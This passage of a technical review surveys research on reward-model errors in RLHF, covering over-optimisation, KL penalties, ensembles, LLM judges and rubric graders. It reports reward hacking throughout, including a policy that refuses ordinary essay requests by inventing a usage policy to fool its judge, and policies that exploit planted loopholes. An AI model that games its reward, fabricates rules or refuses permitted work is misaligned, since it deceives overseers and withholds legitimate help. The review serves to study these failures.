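The results so far concern how quickly a policy improves. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead studies the final policy, and assumes that training reaches the exact best policy under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$.

They also assume that the true rewards of the original policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The reward model's score is a function $f$ of the true reward, and the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 too. Under these assumptions, the KL divergence is the same for every such $f$, and the expected true reward is

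$$\frac{\int_0^1 g(s)\,e^{s/\beta}\,ds}{\int_0^1 e^{s/\beta}\,ds}$$

Here $s$ is a score and $g(s)$ is the true reward of the responses with that score. The exponential comes from the formula for the best policy and gives high scores most of the weight. With $\beta=0.1$, a response scored 1 gets about 150 times the weight of one scored 0.5.

Consider one reward model that reverses the order within the top half of responses and another that reverses it within the bottom half. Each misranks a pair only when both responses fall in the affected half, so both have an accuracy of 75%:

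| Reward model | Accuracy | Expected reward, $\beta=0.1$ | Expected reward, $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 100% | 0.900 | 0.582 |
| Top half reversed | 75% | 0.595 | 0.556 |
| Bottom half reversed | 75% | 0.898 | 0.566 |

An untrained policy has an expected reward of 0.5. With $\beta=0.1$, reversing the top half removes about three quarters of the possible gain, and reversing the bottom half removes almost none of it. With $\beta=1$, training hardly changes the policy, and the effects of the two errors are much closer. The two faulty reward models have the same accuracy and the same reward variance, so neither measure can distinguish them. Harm-aware accuracy can, because it is 75% with the top half reversed but 100% with the bottom half reversed, where all the errors lie below the average score of 0.5.

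Zhang and colleagues conclude that ranking the top responses correctly is enough for good training. How large this top group must be depends on $\beta$. For example, a reward model that orders the top 10% of responses correctly but reverses the order of the other 90% has an accuracy of 19%. Training on it gives an expected reward of 0.64 with $\beta=0.1$ and 0.97 with $\beta=0.02$. A reward model without errors would give 0.98 with $\beta=0.02$.

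The theorem leaves out some important errors. It assumes that the score is a function of the true reward, so two equally good responses always get the same score. This excludes reward models that score the longer of the two higher. The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact optimum, which excludes the slow progress caused by low reward variance or mediocre responses.

### Refining rubrics with better examples

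To learn to distinguish excellent responses from good ones, a reward model needs examples of both, and the starting policy rarely writes excellent ones. Stronger language models can supply them, but the reward model may then learn to reward those models' superficial style. Zhang and colleagues therefore used rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria for a particular prompt. A language model checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets.

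GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric from the prompt alone. The researchers then showed GPT-4.1 two responses and asked it to add or refine criteria to distinguish them. For example, two answers to a medical question tied until a new criterion required the response to say that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis. They repeated this step, each time using the two responses that scored highest under the current rubric.

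The researchers compared responses from a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ("good"), with responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro ("great") and from a mixture of strong models ("diverse"). They used each set of rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO. The win rates are against Qwen3-8B, a fully trained version of the same model, with GPT-4.1 as judge:

| Responses used to refine the rubric | Win rate, general | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance | Accuracy, stronger responses | Accuracy, weaker responses |
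|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

The last two columns show how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 about pairs of responses from Qwen3-8B and from the weaker base model. Ties counted as errors, which is why some figures are below 50%.

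The cleanest comparison is between one good pair and one great pair. The great pair led to higher accuracy on strong responses, slightly lower accuracy on weak ones, and a better policy in all three areas, as we would expect from the theorem. The other rows are harder to interpret because four rounds of refinement raised accuracy on weak responses as well as strong ones, and the diverse pairs gave the best policies despite slightly lower accuracy on strong responses than four ordinary great pairs.

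GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the policies, a deliberate choice to remove differences in criteria between the reward and the judge. The improvement also appeared on benchmarks with criteria written by experts. The score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, rose from 0.300 with the initial rubrics to 0.351 with the diverse pairs. In longer training runs, policies trained with the initial rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly. Over-optimisation still occurred with the diverse pairs, but it began much later.

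### When an error on a rare response matters

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* classifies errors on improbable responses as benign, while *Chasing the Tail* finds that errors among the best responses, which the starting policy rarely writes, can be decisive. These findings are compatible because whether such errors matter depends on how far training moves the policy.

Under Zhang and colleagues' assumptions, training multiplies the probability of the highest-scoring responses by about $1/\beta$ when $\beta$ is small. The reward model from the earlier example ranks everything correctly except the worst one in 1,000 responses, which it scores highest. These bad responses make up about 1% of the trained policy's output with $\beta=0.1$, 9.5% with $\beta=0.01$, and 63% with $\beta=0.001$. The KL divergences are 1.3, 3.6 and 5.9, almost the same as for best-of-10, best-of-100 and best-of-1,000.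 If the scores had extreme outliers, rare responses could become common at a much larger $\beta$.

The proof that errors on improbable responses are benign also covers very little training. It compares a policy trained on the true reward with one trained on a reward model that is wrong only about some rare responses. It guarantees that the two policies stay within a distance $\epsilon$ of each other up to time $T$ only if the starting probability of those responses is below a threshold, which in the simplest case is proportional to $\epsilon\,e^{-10T}$. If the errors are no larger than 1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the threshold is about one in a million for $T=1$ and 4 in 100 billion for $T=2$. With the paper's learning rate of 0.1, $T=1$ is only about ten steps. In practice, such errors may stay harmless for much longer.

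The boundary between harmful and benign errors also moves during training. In the uniform example, the policy's average score rises from 0.5 to 0.9 with $\beta=0.1$, so an error among responses scored around 0.7 lies above the average at the start and below it at the end. Harm-aware accuracy measured on the starting policy can't account for this, which may be one reason it predicts the final result so poorly.

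### Changing the reward model's training loss

None of these three works trains a reward model on a loss that weights each error by its effect on the policy. Razin and colleagues vary the training data, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* changes the evaluation, and Zhang and colleagues change how a language model writes rubrics. For future work, Razin and colleagues suggest training reward models to leave a larger margin between the two scores, which might raise reward variance.

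Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, change the loss itself. They start from a side effect of the Bradley-Terry loss. If $h_c$ and $h_r$ are the reward model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses, the gradient for the final scoring layer has size

$$\big(1-\sigma(r_c-r_r)\big)\,\|h_c-h_r\|$$

where $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the two scores. The first factor is large when the reward model ranks the pair wrongly. The second depends only on how differently it represents the two responses. A correct program and a copy with one fatal mistake may have nearly the same representation, so the pair has little influence on training even if the reward model ranks it wrongly.

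NormBT multiplies each pair's loss by $\mu/\|h_c-h_r\|$, where $\mu$ is a running average of the distances $\|h_c-h_r\|$. Suppose two pairs have distances of 2 and 10, and the reward model gives both responses in each pair the same score. Under the ordinary loss, the gradients for the scoring layer have sizes of 1 and 5. With $\mu=6$, NormBT makes both 3. The correction is approximate for the rest of the network, because the distance gives only an upper bound on the gradient there.

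Xie and colleagues report that NormBT improved reward-model performance with two base models and two datasets, including gains of more than 5% on RewardBench's reasoning category, where the representations are closest together. NormBT could therefore help a reward model distinguish very similar strong responses. But its weights don't depend on the policy, so a pair the policy never generates gets the same weight as an equally close pair it generates often.

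## Do re-weighting, joint training and pessimism work for reward models?

Re-weighting, joint training and pessimistic reward models have each improved a language model in at least one smaller test. Developers of large models are known to rely on only two measures of this kind, KL penalties and new labels for the current policy's responses. In the main re-weighting experiment, most of the gain seems to have come from loosening the KL penalty, not from the weights.

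### Re-weighting old preference pairs

Ackermann and colleagues use the density ratio of a preference pair as its weight in the Bradley-Terry loss. Their method, off-policy corrected reward modelling (OCRM), needs no new labels:

1. Sample pairs of responses from the original policy, label them, and train a reward model on them with equal weights.
2. Train the policy against this reward model for 100,000 samples.
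3. Calculate how much more or less likely the current policy is to write each old pair, and train a new reward model on the same pairs with the resulting weights.
4. Reset PPO's value function, and continue training the policy against the new reward model. The KL penalty now measures distance from the current policy instead of the original one.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

In theory the reward model should change after every policy update, but that would be far too slow. Retraining it more often than every 100,000 samples also gave worse results, perhaps because the value function takes time to adjust to each new reward model.

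Re-weighting is useful because more data of the same kind may not be enough. Suppose answers get better up to 200 words and worse after that, but the reward model can only fit a straight line. If the old policy mostly wrote short answers, the best line slopes upwards, and a million more short answers won't change that. For a policy that now writes 400-word answers, the best line slopes downwards. With enough data, weighting leads to this downward line, as long as the old policy wrote some long answers. This removes one source of error, but Ackermann and colleagues note that the policy may still not converge to the best one.

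The weights also cause a problem when data is limited. The paper's bound on the reward model's excess loss is proportional to the largest possible weight divided by the square root of the number of pairs. If that weight is ten times as big, it takes about 100 times as many pairs to keep the bound the same. The largest weight can be enormous for long responses.

The researchers deal with this by flattening the weights. If $\rho$ is the density ratio of a pair, its weight in the language model experiments is

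$$\left(\frac{\rho}{0.9+0.1\rho}\right)^{0.001}$$

The fraction can't exceed 10, so no weight can exceed $10^{0.001}$, or about 1.002. A weight falls to 0.9 only if the pair becomes about $10^{46}$ times less likely. This can happen to a pair with 100 tokens in total if each token becomes about a third as likely, but most weights probably stay close to 1.

The main experiments used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth. The table shows how often it preferred the policy's response to a reference response:

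| Task and policy | DPO | PPO or GRPO | OCRM, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Only the first row is an average over several runs. The improvement also appeared when GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial model, both labelled the pairs and judged the results, with a win rate of 70.4% compared with 57.0% for PPO. Training took 19% longer than with PPO.

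However, OCRM changes several things at once. In single runs with Pythia 1B, the researchers added some of the changes separately:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, resetting the value function | 60.0% |
| PPO, moving the KL reference to the current policy | 67.5% |
| OCRM, two stages | 68.6% |
| OCRM, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference without training a new reward model accounts for 7.9 of the 9 points that two-stage OCRM gains over PPO. The remaining 1.1 points are well within the variation between runs. The researchers didn't test a new reward model trained with equal weights. Such a model would make somewhat different errors from the old one, and switching to it might help by itself. When they tried exponents from 0.001 to 0.03, the win rate varied between 70.0% and 74.4% with no clear trend.

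The staged procedure has therefore worked in small tests, but there is little evidence that the weights themselves help. The chat responses had at most 106 tokens, and much longer responses would worsen the variance problem.

### Unlabelled responses and new labels

OCRM can only re-weight responses that the old policy wrote. DIAL, from *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025), also uses unlabelled responses from the current policy. The reward model learns preferences from the old labelled pairs, while a second network estimates the Wasserstein distance between the reward model's internal representations of old and new responses. DIAL also trains the reward model to reduce this distance, in the hope that whatever distinguishes good responses from bad ones in the old data will also distinguish them in the new data.

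Matching the representations doesn't guarantee this. In Wu and Choudhury's example, the reward model learns to pick out the one vegetable in a group of fruits, and must then pick out the one fruit in a group of vegetables. It could match the two sets of representations and do well on the old groups by learning to favour anything that isn't a fruit, rather than the odd one out. Progress in training could cause a similar problem. If half of the old responses were good and 90% of the new ones are, making the two sets look alike means representing many good new responses like bad old ones.

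Most of the tests change the domain rather than the policy. With a 2-billion-parameter model, DIAL raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1% on preferences translated into Korean, Thai and Chinese. When a reward model trained on short essay fragments had to score whole essays, DIAL raised its correlation with human scores from 0.52 to 0.58. A reward model trained on labelled whole essays reached 0.86.

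Wu and Choudhury also ran one test during policy training, in which the policy had to decide whether to comply with or refuse prompts that sounded harmful. After each epoch, they adapted the reward model to new responses from the policy. Across three seeds, the policy improved faster and did better on held-out prompts than it did with a fixed reward model. This is encouraging, but the test was small and the right behaviour on this task is unusually easy to define.

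New labels for the current policy's responses supply information that neither method can. According to Gao and colleagues' formula, retraining on these labels reduces over-optimisation, though each extra round helps less. The drawback is the cost of collecting new judgements every time the policy changes. Developers still use this approach at scale. Ackermann and colleagues note that Llama 3 went through several rounds of sampling responses, labelling them and retraining, but a production run like this doesn't show how much the new labels contributed. The main comparisons for OCRM and DIAL don't include a policy trained with new labels, so we don't know how much of the benefit of new labels these cheaper methods recover.

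### Treating both models as one problem

Bilevel methods account for how changing the reward model changes the policy, and therefore the responses that the reward model has to score. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a lower level that trains the policy to maximise the reward and an upper level that adjusts the reward model so that the resulting policy better matches human preferences.

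PARL, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2023, set up RLHF in this way. Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, write out the version from SAIL, a later method:

$$\min_r\; -\mathbb{E}_{y_c,\,y_r\sim\pi_r}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi_r = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

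The loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, but the labelled pairs come from $\pi_r$, the policy that results from training on $r$. Minimising it directly would require differentiating through all of policy training, which is also the difficulty with OMD in control. Penalty-based methods, such as those of Shen, Yang and Chen (2025), avoid this by letting the policy fall short of the optimum and adding a penalty for the shortfall. SAIL instead uses the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, as DPO does, which gives the DPO loss on responses sampled from the current policy.

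This removes the mismatch between the reward model's data and the policy's responses, but the upper loss still measures how well the reward model predicts preferences, not how good the responses are. Suppose answers A and B about ice are equally likely at first, $\beta$ is 0.5, and the true reward gap between them is 0.8. A policy that always wrote A would have a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, because nobody can predict a choice between two identical answers. The loss is 0.672 if the reward model learns the true gap and 0.668 if it learns a gap of 0.5. The smaller gap makes the policy write B more often, so more pairs contain two different answers, and the reward model can predict those choices better than chance. Minimising this loss would therefore favour the slightly worse policy.

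Tests of bilevel methods on text have been small. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses four-layer transformers for both the reward model and the language model, which learns to write tweets with positive sentiment. Its bilevel method clearly outperformed standard RLHF. PARL's tests used simulated robots. Exact bilevel training of large language models is still mostly a proposal.

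### Updating the scorer during training

A simpler kind of joint training alternates between updating the policy and the model that scores it. This can help only if the updates contain outside information about quality. If a reward model gives the wrong answer about ice a higher score and labels new pairs by its own scores, retraining it on those labels reinforces the mistake.

Labeling preferences by agreement between responses doesn't reliably solve this. Ackermann and colleagues tested a version of Reward Learning on Policy, a 2024 method that samples ten responses to each prompt and groups those that imply one another. If one group is large enough, the method labels a response from it as preferred to a response from another group, so a mistake that the policy makes often can be labeled as preferred. Their reimplementation did worse than ordinary PPO in three of four tests.

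The system in *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gets its outside information from mathematics problems with known answers. A rule-based checker extracts the final answer from each response and compares it with the reference. In a preliminary test, 96% of the responses that the checker accepted were correct, so its acceptances are reliable. But its rejections are unreliable, because it accepted only 63% of all correct responses, often failing to recognise answers in an unusual format.

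At each step, the policy writes 16 responses to a problem, and a reward model that also sees the reference answer scores them for a GRPO update. Cooper then picks a response that the checker accepts and asks a language model to rewrite it so that it reaches a wrong answer. Once the checker rejects the rewritten version, the pair becomes a training example for the reward model. The average scores on five mathematics benchmarks were:

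| Reward | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.6 | 38.5 |
| Rule-based checker | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Fixed reward model | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| Cooper | 58.0 | 42.7 |

(The paper gives Qwen's averages as 54.9 before training and 38.9 with the fixed reward model, but the individual scores give the figures above.)

With the fixed reward model, the Qwen policy's reward jumped to almost 1 around step 120 while its accuracy collapsed. Updating the reward model prevented this, even though the reward model's benchmark accuracy stayed near 89.7%.

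Cooper scores only about half a point higher than the checker alone. It also depends on a tool that can check answers, which Hong and colleagues list as a limitation.

Dynalize, from Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, works on tasks that no program can check. It keeps the reward model fixed and subtracts penalties from its score:

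$$r_t(x,y) = r(x,y) - 0.5\sum_{j\in\mathcal B_t} h_j(x,y)$$

Here $\mathcal B_t$ is the current list of penalties, and $h_j$ is 1 if the response shows behaviour $j$ and 0 otherwise. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses and looks for bad habits among those that the reward model favours. It can add one penalty each time, such as one for asking several questions at once. A smaller language model then checks every response against the list, and the system drops penalties that the policy no longer triggers.

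Baldo and colleagues trained a model with 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time, as a clinical counsellor and as a writer of short stories. They measured quality with separate benchmarks, which also use a language model as judge:

| | Counselling (1 to 6) | Stories (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only, best checkpoint | 3.69 | 58.9 |
| Reward model only, last checkpoint | 3.37 | 54.8 |
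| Dynalize, best checkpoint | 3.92 | 62.1 |
| Dynalize, last checkpoint | 3.80 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, about 60% of the counsellor's replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Dynalize's last checkpoint beat the best checkpoint from training on the reward model alone, so Dynalize helped more than stopping early would have.

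The outside information here is a second language model's judgement of which habits are bad. The same model scored the benchmarks, so the results could partly reflect its preferences. Two other judges confirmed the counselling result, with leads of 0.46 and 0.64 points at the end of training, but the story results come from only the first judge. Dynalize also can't penalise a habit until the policy has started to show it.

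Baldo and colleagues also tried correcting the reward model. They built about 15,000 new pairs in which the preferred response triggered no penalty and the rejected one did, added them to the original set of roughly 30,000, and retrained. The new reward model was 78.6% accurate, compared with 78.5% before. A new policy trained on it soon developed other habits that exploited the reward model, and its benchmark score again rose and then fell. The added pairs were not new human labels, and the correction was tried for only one round, but the result suggests that fixing known errors once isn't enough.

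Cooper and Dynalize give the best evidence for updating the scorer during training. Cooper's test was small, and Dynalize's was moderately large but covered only two tasks.

### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble can make a reward model pessimistic, just as it can a dynamics model. In 2023, Coste and colleagues trained several reward models with different random seeds. They optimised the policy against either the lowest score or the average score minus a penalty for disagreement. Both rules almost eliminated over-optimisation with best-of-$n$ and reduced it with PPO. Under PPO, combining either rule with a small KL penalty prevented over-optimisation without lowering the ground-truth reward.

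Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive these rules from one formula. If the reward of a response is uncertain and the policy has a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the pessimistic reward is

$$\tilde r = -\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

where the average runs over the possible rewards. Suppose five reward models all score answer A at 0.6 but score answer B at 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0:

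| Rule | Score of B | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average (very large $\beta$) | 0.70 | B |
| $\beta=1$ | 0.67 | B |
| $\beta=0.1$ | 0.45 | A |
| Lowest score ($\beta$ close to 0) | 0.30 | A |

Subtracting a penalty proportional to the variance approximates the formula when $\beta$ is large compared with the disagreement. The formula also implies that a policy with a weaker KL penalty needs a more pessimistic reward. As with dynamics models, this caution leads to a worse choice if the average was right. Here, choosing A would lose 0.1.

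Eisenstein and colleagues later concluded in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that using different seeds, or even different models, doesn't guarantee different errors in the responses that optimisation finds. It also cites a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual error. Gleave and Irving attributed this partly to starting all members from the same language model. As with dynamics models, a penalty for disagreement between members misses the errors they all share.

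Another option is to estimate uncertainty without an ensemble. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this for best-of-$n$, subtracting an uncertainty estimate from each response's score before choosing the highest. It is hard to find an estimate that is large for unfamiliar responses whose scores are likely to be wrong but small for responses that are merely unusual.

Reward-model ensembles have worked in small tests. They also multiply the cost of scoring, since every member has to score every response.

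### KL penalties and other limits on the policy

A KL penalty is the closest counterpart to MBPO's short rollouts, since both keep a learned model's inputs close to its training data. But MBPO keeps collecting real data, so its final policy can be very different from its first one, whereas a KL penalty towards a fixed reference keeps the final policy close to that reference. In the ice example with $\beta=0.5$, even the best policy under this penalty gives the wrong answer 17% of the time.

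KL penalties are standard in RLHF and often help. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), training with a well-chosen KL penalty raised the win rate of a 3-billion-parameter model from 26.3% to 52.8%, and that of a half-billion-parameter model from 12.8% to 16.9%. Training without such a penalty usually helped only modestly.

A KL penalty tied to the original policy can also substantially limit useful learning. In the OCRM experiments, moving the KL reference raised the win rate by almost 8 points. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* likewise found that moving the reference during training was sometimes better than keeping it fixed.

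A pessimistic reward model may make the KL penalty unnecessary. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes an ordinary reward model to avoid overestimating unfamiliar responses. A policy trained with PPO on the pessimistic model did better without a KL penalty than with one. With the ordinary model, removing the penalty led to reward hacking. This suggests that adding a KL penalty when the reward model is already pessimistic can limit improvement without any benefit.

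Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, limit the direction of the policy's updates instead of its distance from a reference. They first train briefly on clean examples and record the main directions in which the weights change, then allow reinforcement learning to change the weights only along those directions. They tested this on a 3-billion-parameter model with mathematics problems that contained a planted loophole. Under ordinary training, the model learned to exploit the loophole within about 50 steps, and its true reward fell to zero by the end of the second epoch. With the restriction, the true reward was still above 0.5.

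Allowing only one direction delayed the exploitation longest, but allowing ten gave a higher peak reward (0.541 against 0.522). This is the usual trade-off between safety and room to learn. The study is preliminary, and a planted loophole differs from the errors of a learned reward model.

### Robust objectives

Li and colleagues make SAIL's objective pessimistic by assuming that every preference probability could be wrong by up to $\rho$, in whichever direction is worst for the policy. They prove that the worst-case loss is exactly

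$$L_{\text{SAIL}} + \rho\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\left|\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}\right|$$

The extra term penalises any change in the relative probabilities of two responses, whether or not the change is an improvement. It therefore acts much like another KL penalty.

They tested it on an artificial problem with 12 possible responses per prompt and preference probabilities that were wrong by up to 0.075:

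| | Ordinary SAIL | Robust SAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with the correct preferences | 0.6923 | 0.6931 |
| Loss with the worst-case preferences | 0.6960 | 0.6932 |
| Average change in log ratio | 0.4928 | 0.0025 |

The robust version had a lower worst-case loss in all ten runs because it learned almost nothing from any of the preferences, including the wrong ones. The last row shows that its policy had barely moved from the reference, and a policy identical to the reference has a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.6931.

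## Does the same gap appear in language-model judges, rubrics and step-by-step evaluators?

Many developers now use evaluators that produce more than the single score of an ordinary reward model. A judge is a language model that usually writes out its reasons before scoring a response or choosing between two. A rubric grader checks a response against a list of criteria for that prompt. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, such as each line of a calculation.

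Language-model judges, rubrics and step-by-step evaluators are easier to inspect, but all three can do well on a fixed test and still give poor results when a policy trains on them.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A judge can pick the better response for a bad reason. For example, when someone writes that their presentation went terribly, the judge may prefer the more sympathetic reply only because it has bullet points. A policy trained with this judge may learn to write bullet points.

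*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Gemini 3 Pro, a large commercial model, wrote a reference explanation for each pair of responses and checked whether a judge's reasons matched it. On 53 pairs that people also checked, Gemini's verdicts agreed well with theirs (an F1 score of 0.90).

On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, the judges Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B chose the preferred response 74.1% and 74.7% of the time. But 40% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts had the wrong reasons, compared with 59% of RRM-32B's. Each judge then provided the reward for training an 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO: +1 when the judge preferred the policy's response to a reference response, and −1 otherwise. The reward rose steadily with both judges, but the policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B and got worse with RRM-32B.

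Across all the judges they used for training, the correlations with the policy's average score on eight tests were:

| Benchmark for the judge | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts with matching reasons |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| PPE Preference | 0.22 | 0.96 |

These correlations come from only seven judges, six of which are versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The seventh, RRM-32B, accounts for most of the contrast. Among the other six, the HelpSteer3 correlations are 0.81 for verdicts alone and 0.90 for verdicts with matching reasons. With seven judges, the usual 95% interval for a correlation of 0.37 runs from about −0.5 to 0.9. The study is good evidence that accuracy can fail to reveal a bad judge, but not that accuracy is generally a poor guide.

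Lai and colleagues also trained judges in two ways, rewarding either any correct verdict or only correct verdicts with matching reasons:

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Share of these with wrong reasons | Policy's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 72.9% | 45.8% | 58.1 |
| 8B, rewarded for verdicts | 72.9% | 44.6% | 57.6 |
| 8B, rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 73.1% | 34.6% | 59.7 |
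| 14B, untrained | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| 14B, rewarded for verdicts | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| 14B, rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

The policy scored 53.9 before training. Checking the reasons seems to help, but it also gives the judge extra information from a much stronger model. Almost all of the policies' improvement was on tests of general conversation, and at least one of these, Arena-Hard, also uses a language model as judge.

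Rewarding a judge for its reasoning gives it another reward to exploit. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes judges trained to produce critiques similar to human ones. When the reward was the share of human points covered, the judge learned to write far too many critiques. A reward that also penalised extra points worked for longer, but eventually the judge repeated the same critique over and over while its verdicts got worse.

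### Do judges that reason first train better policies?

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used the open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. They trained smaller judges on its scores, then trained policies with GRPO on the smaller judges' scores. Agreement with the gold judge is on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance:

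| Smaller judge | Agreement | Policies' gold score during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rises, then falls |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Rises, then falls |
| 8B, reasoning learned by trial and error | 86.0 | Rises, then falls |
| 4B, reasoning first copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| 8B, reasoning first copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | Keeps rising |

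The third and fourth judges agree with the gold judge almost equally often but have opposite effects on the policies, so agreement rates don't distinguish the two outcomes.

However, a Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge earned its high gold scores by refusing ordinary requests in a way that fooled the gold judge. Asked for a short essay on habits that lead to success, it claimed that a usage policy forbade writing essays, made up the text of that policy, and added a note praising its own refusal. All 100 responses the researchers inspected used this strategy. The gold judge still gave the policy high scores after the researchers rewrote the instructions to warn against the trick. The policy also scored about 90% on Arena-Hard's creative writing section, where GPT-4.1 is the judge.

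In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found the opposite ranking. They first trained a 32-billion-parameter model to predict which of two Reddit stories had more votes, and it was right 79% of the time. This gold judge then labelled story pairs to train smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some learned to answer directly by imitating the labels, and others learned through GRPO to reason before answering.

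The researchers then used each judge to train story-writing policies by online DPO. The policy wrote two stories for a prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and the policy learned from the pair unless the two verdicts cancelled out. The researchers rated the trained policies by Elo, a scale for win rates, with the gold judge deciding each comparison.

The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judge that answered directly led to a higher peak Elo. The direct judges' average lead across all eight was 126 points, equivalent to winning about two thirds of head-to-head comparisons. One reasoning judge produced a better policy partway through its training, when it was 79.2% accurate, than it did once finished, when it was 82.3% accurate.

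Better judges did help in other comparisons. Fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter judge greatly improved its accuracy and raised the peak quality of the policy. Larger judges usually led to better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. As with scalar reward models, large differences in accuracy were a useful guide to policy quality, but small ones could be misleading.

The two studies disagree about whether reasoning helps judges, but in each, the best policies came from judges that worked like the gold judge. Liu and colleagues' gold judge reasons before scoring, while Raychev and colleagues' answers directly. The rankings may therefore partly reflect similarity to the gold judge. Raychev and colleagues raise this possibility, and when a different language model compared 80 pairs of stories, those from the policy trained with a direct-answer judge won only 42 times.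 Their two kinds of judge were also trained differently. Neither study used human ratings of the final policies, so we don't know which kind of judge leads to responses that people prefer. Policies with high Elo could also write repetitively. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy trained with the direct-answer judge began with the same line.

### How accurate checks can add up to a misleading score

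A rubric reward is the weighted share of criteria that the grader marks as met. It can mislead because the grader misjudges a criterion or the list of criteria is incomplete.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separated these two failures. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on medical and science questions, using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (gpt-oss-120b). A panel of three leading models then graded the same responses with the same rubrics. The weak grader agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong grader agreed on about 92% of both.

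Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the grader had newly credited and computed the weighted share that all three panel models rejected:

| Grader | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The most common mistake was to credit a two-part criterion when the response contained only one part. With the weak grader, the medical policy's score on HealthBench peaked at step 200 and later lost a quarter of its gain. With the strong grader, the score was still improving at the end, so in this case a more accurate grader did produce a better policy.

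It didn't solve the second problem. The panel of three models preferred the medical policy trained with the strong grader on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

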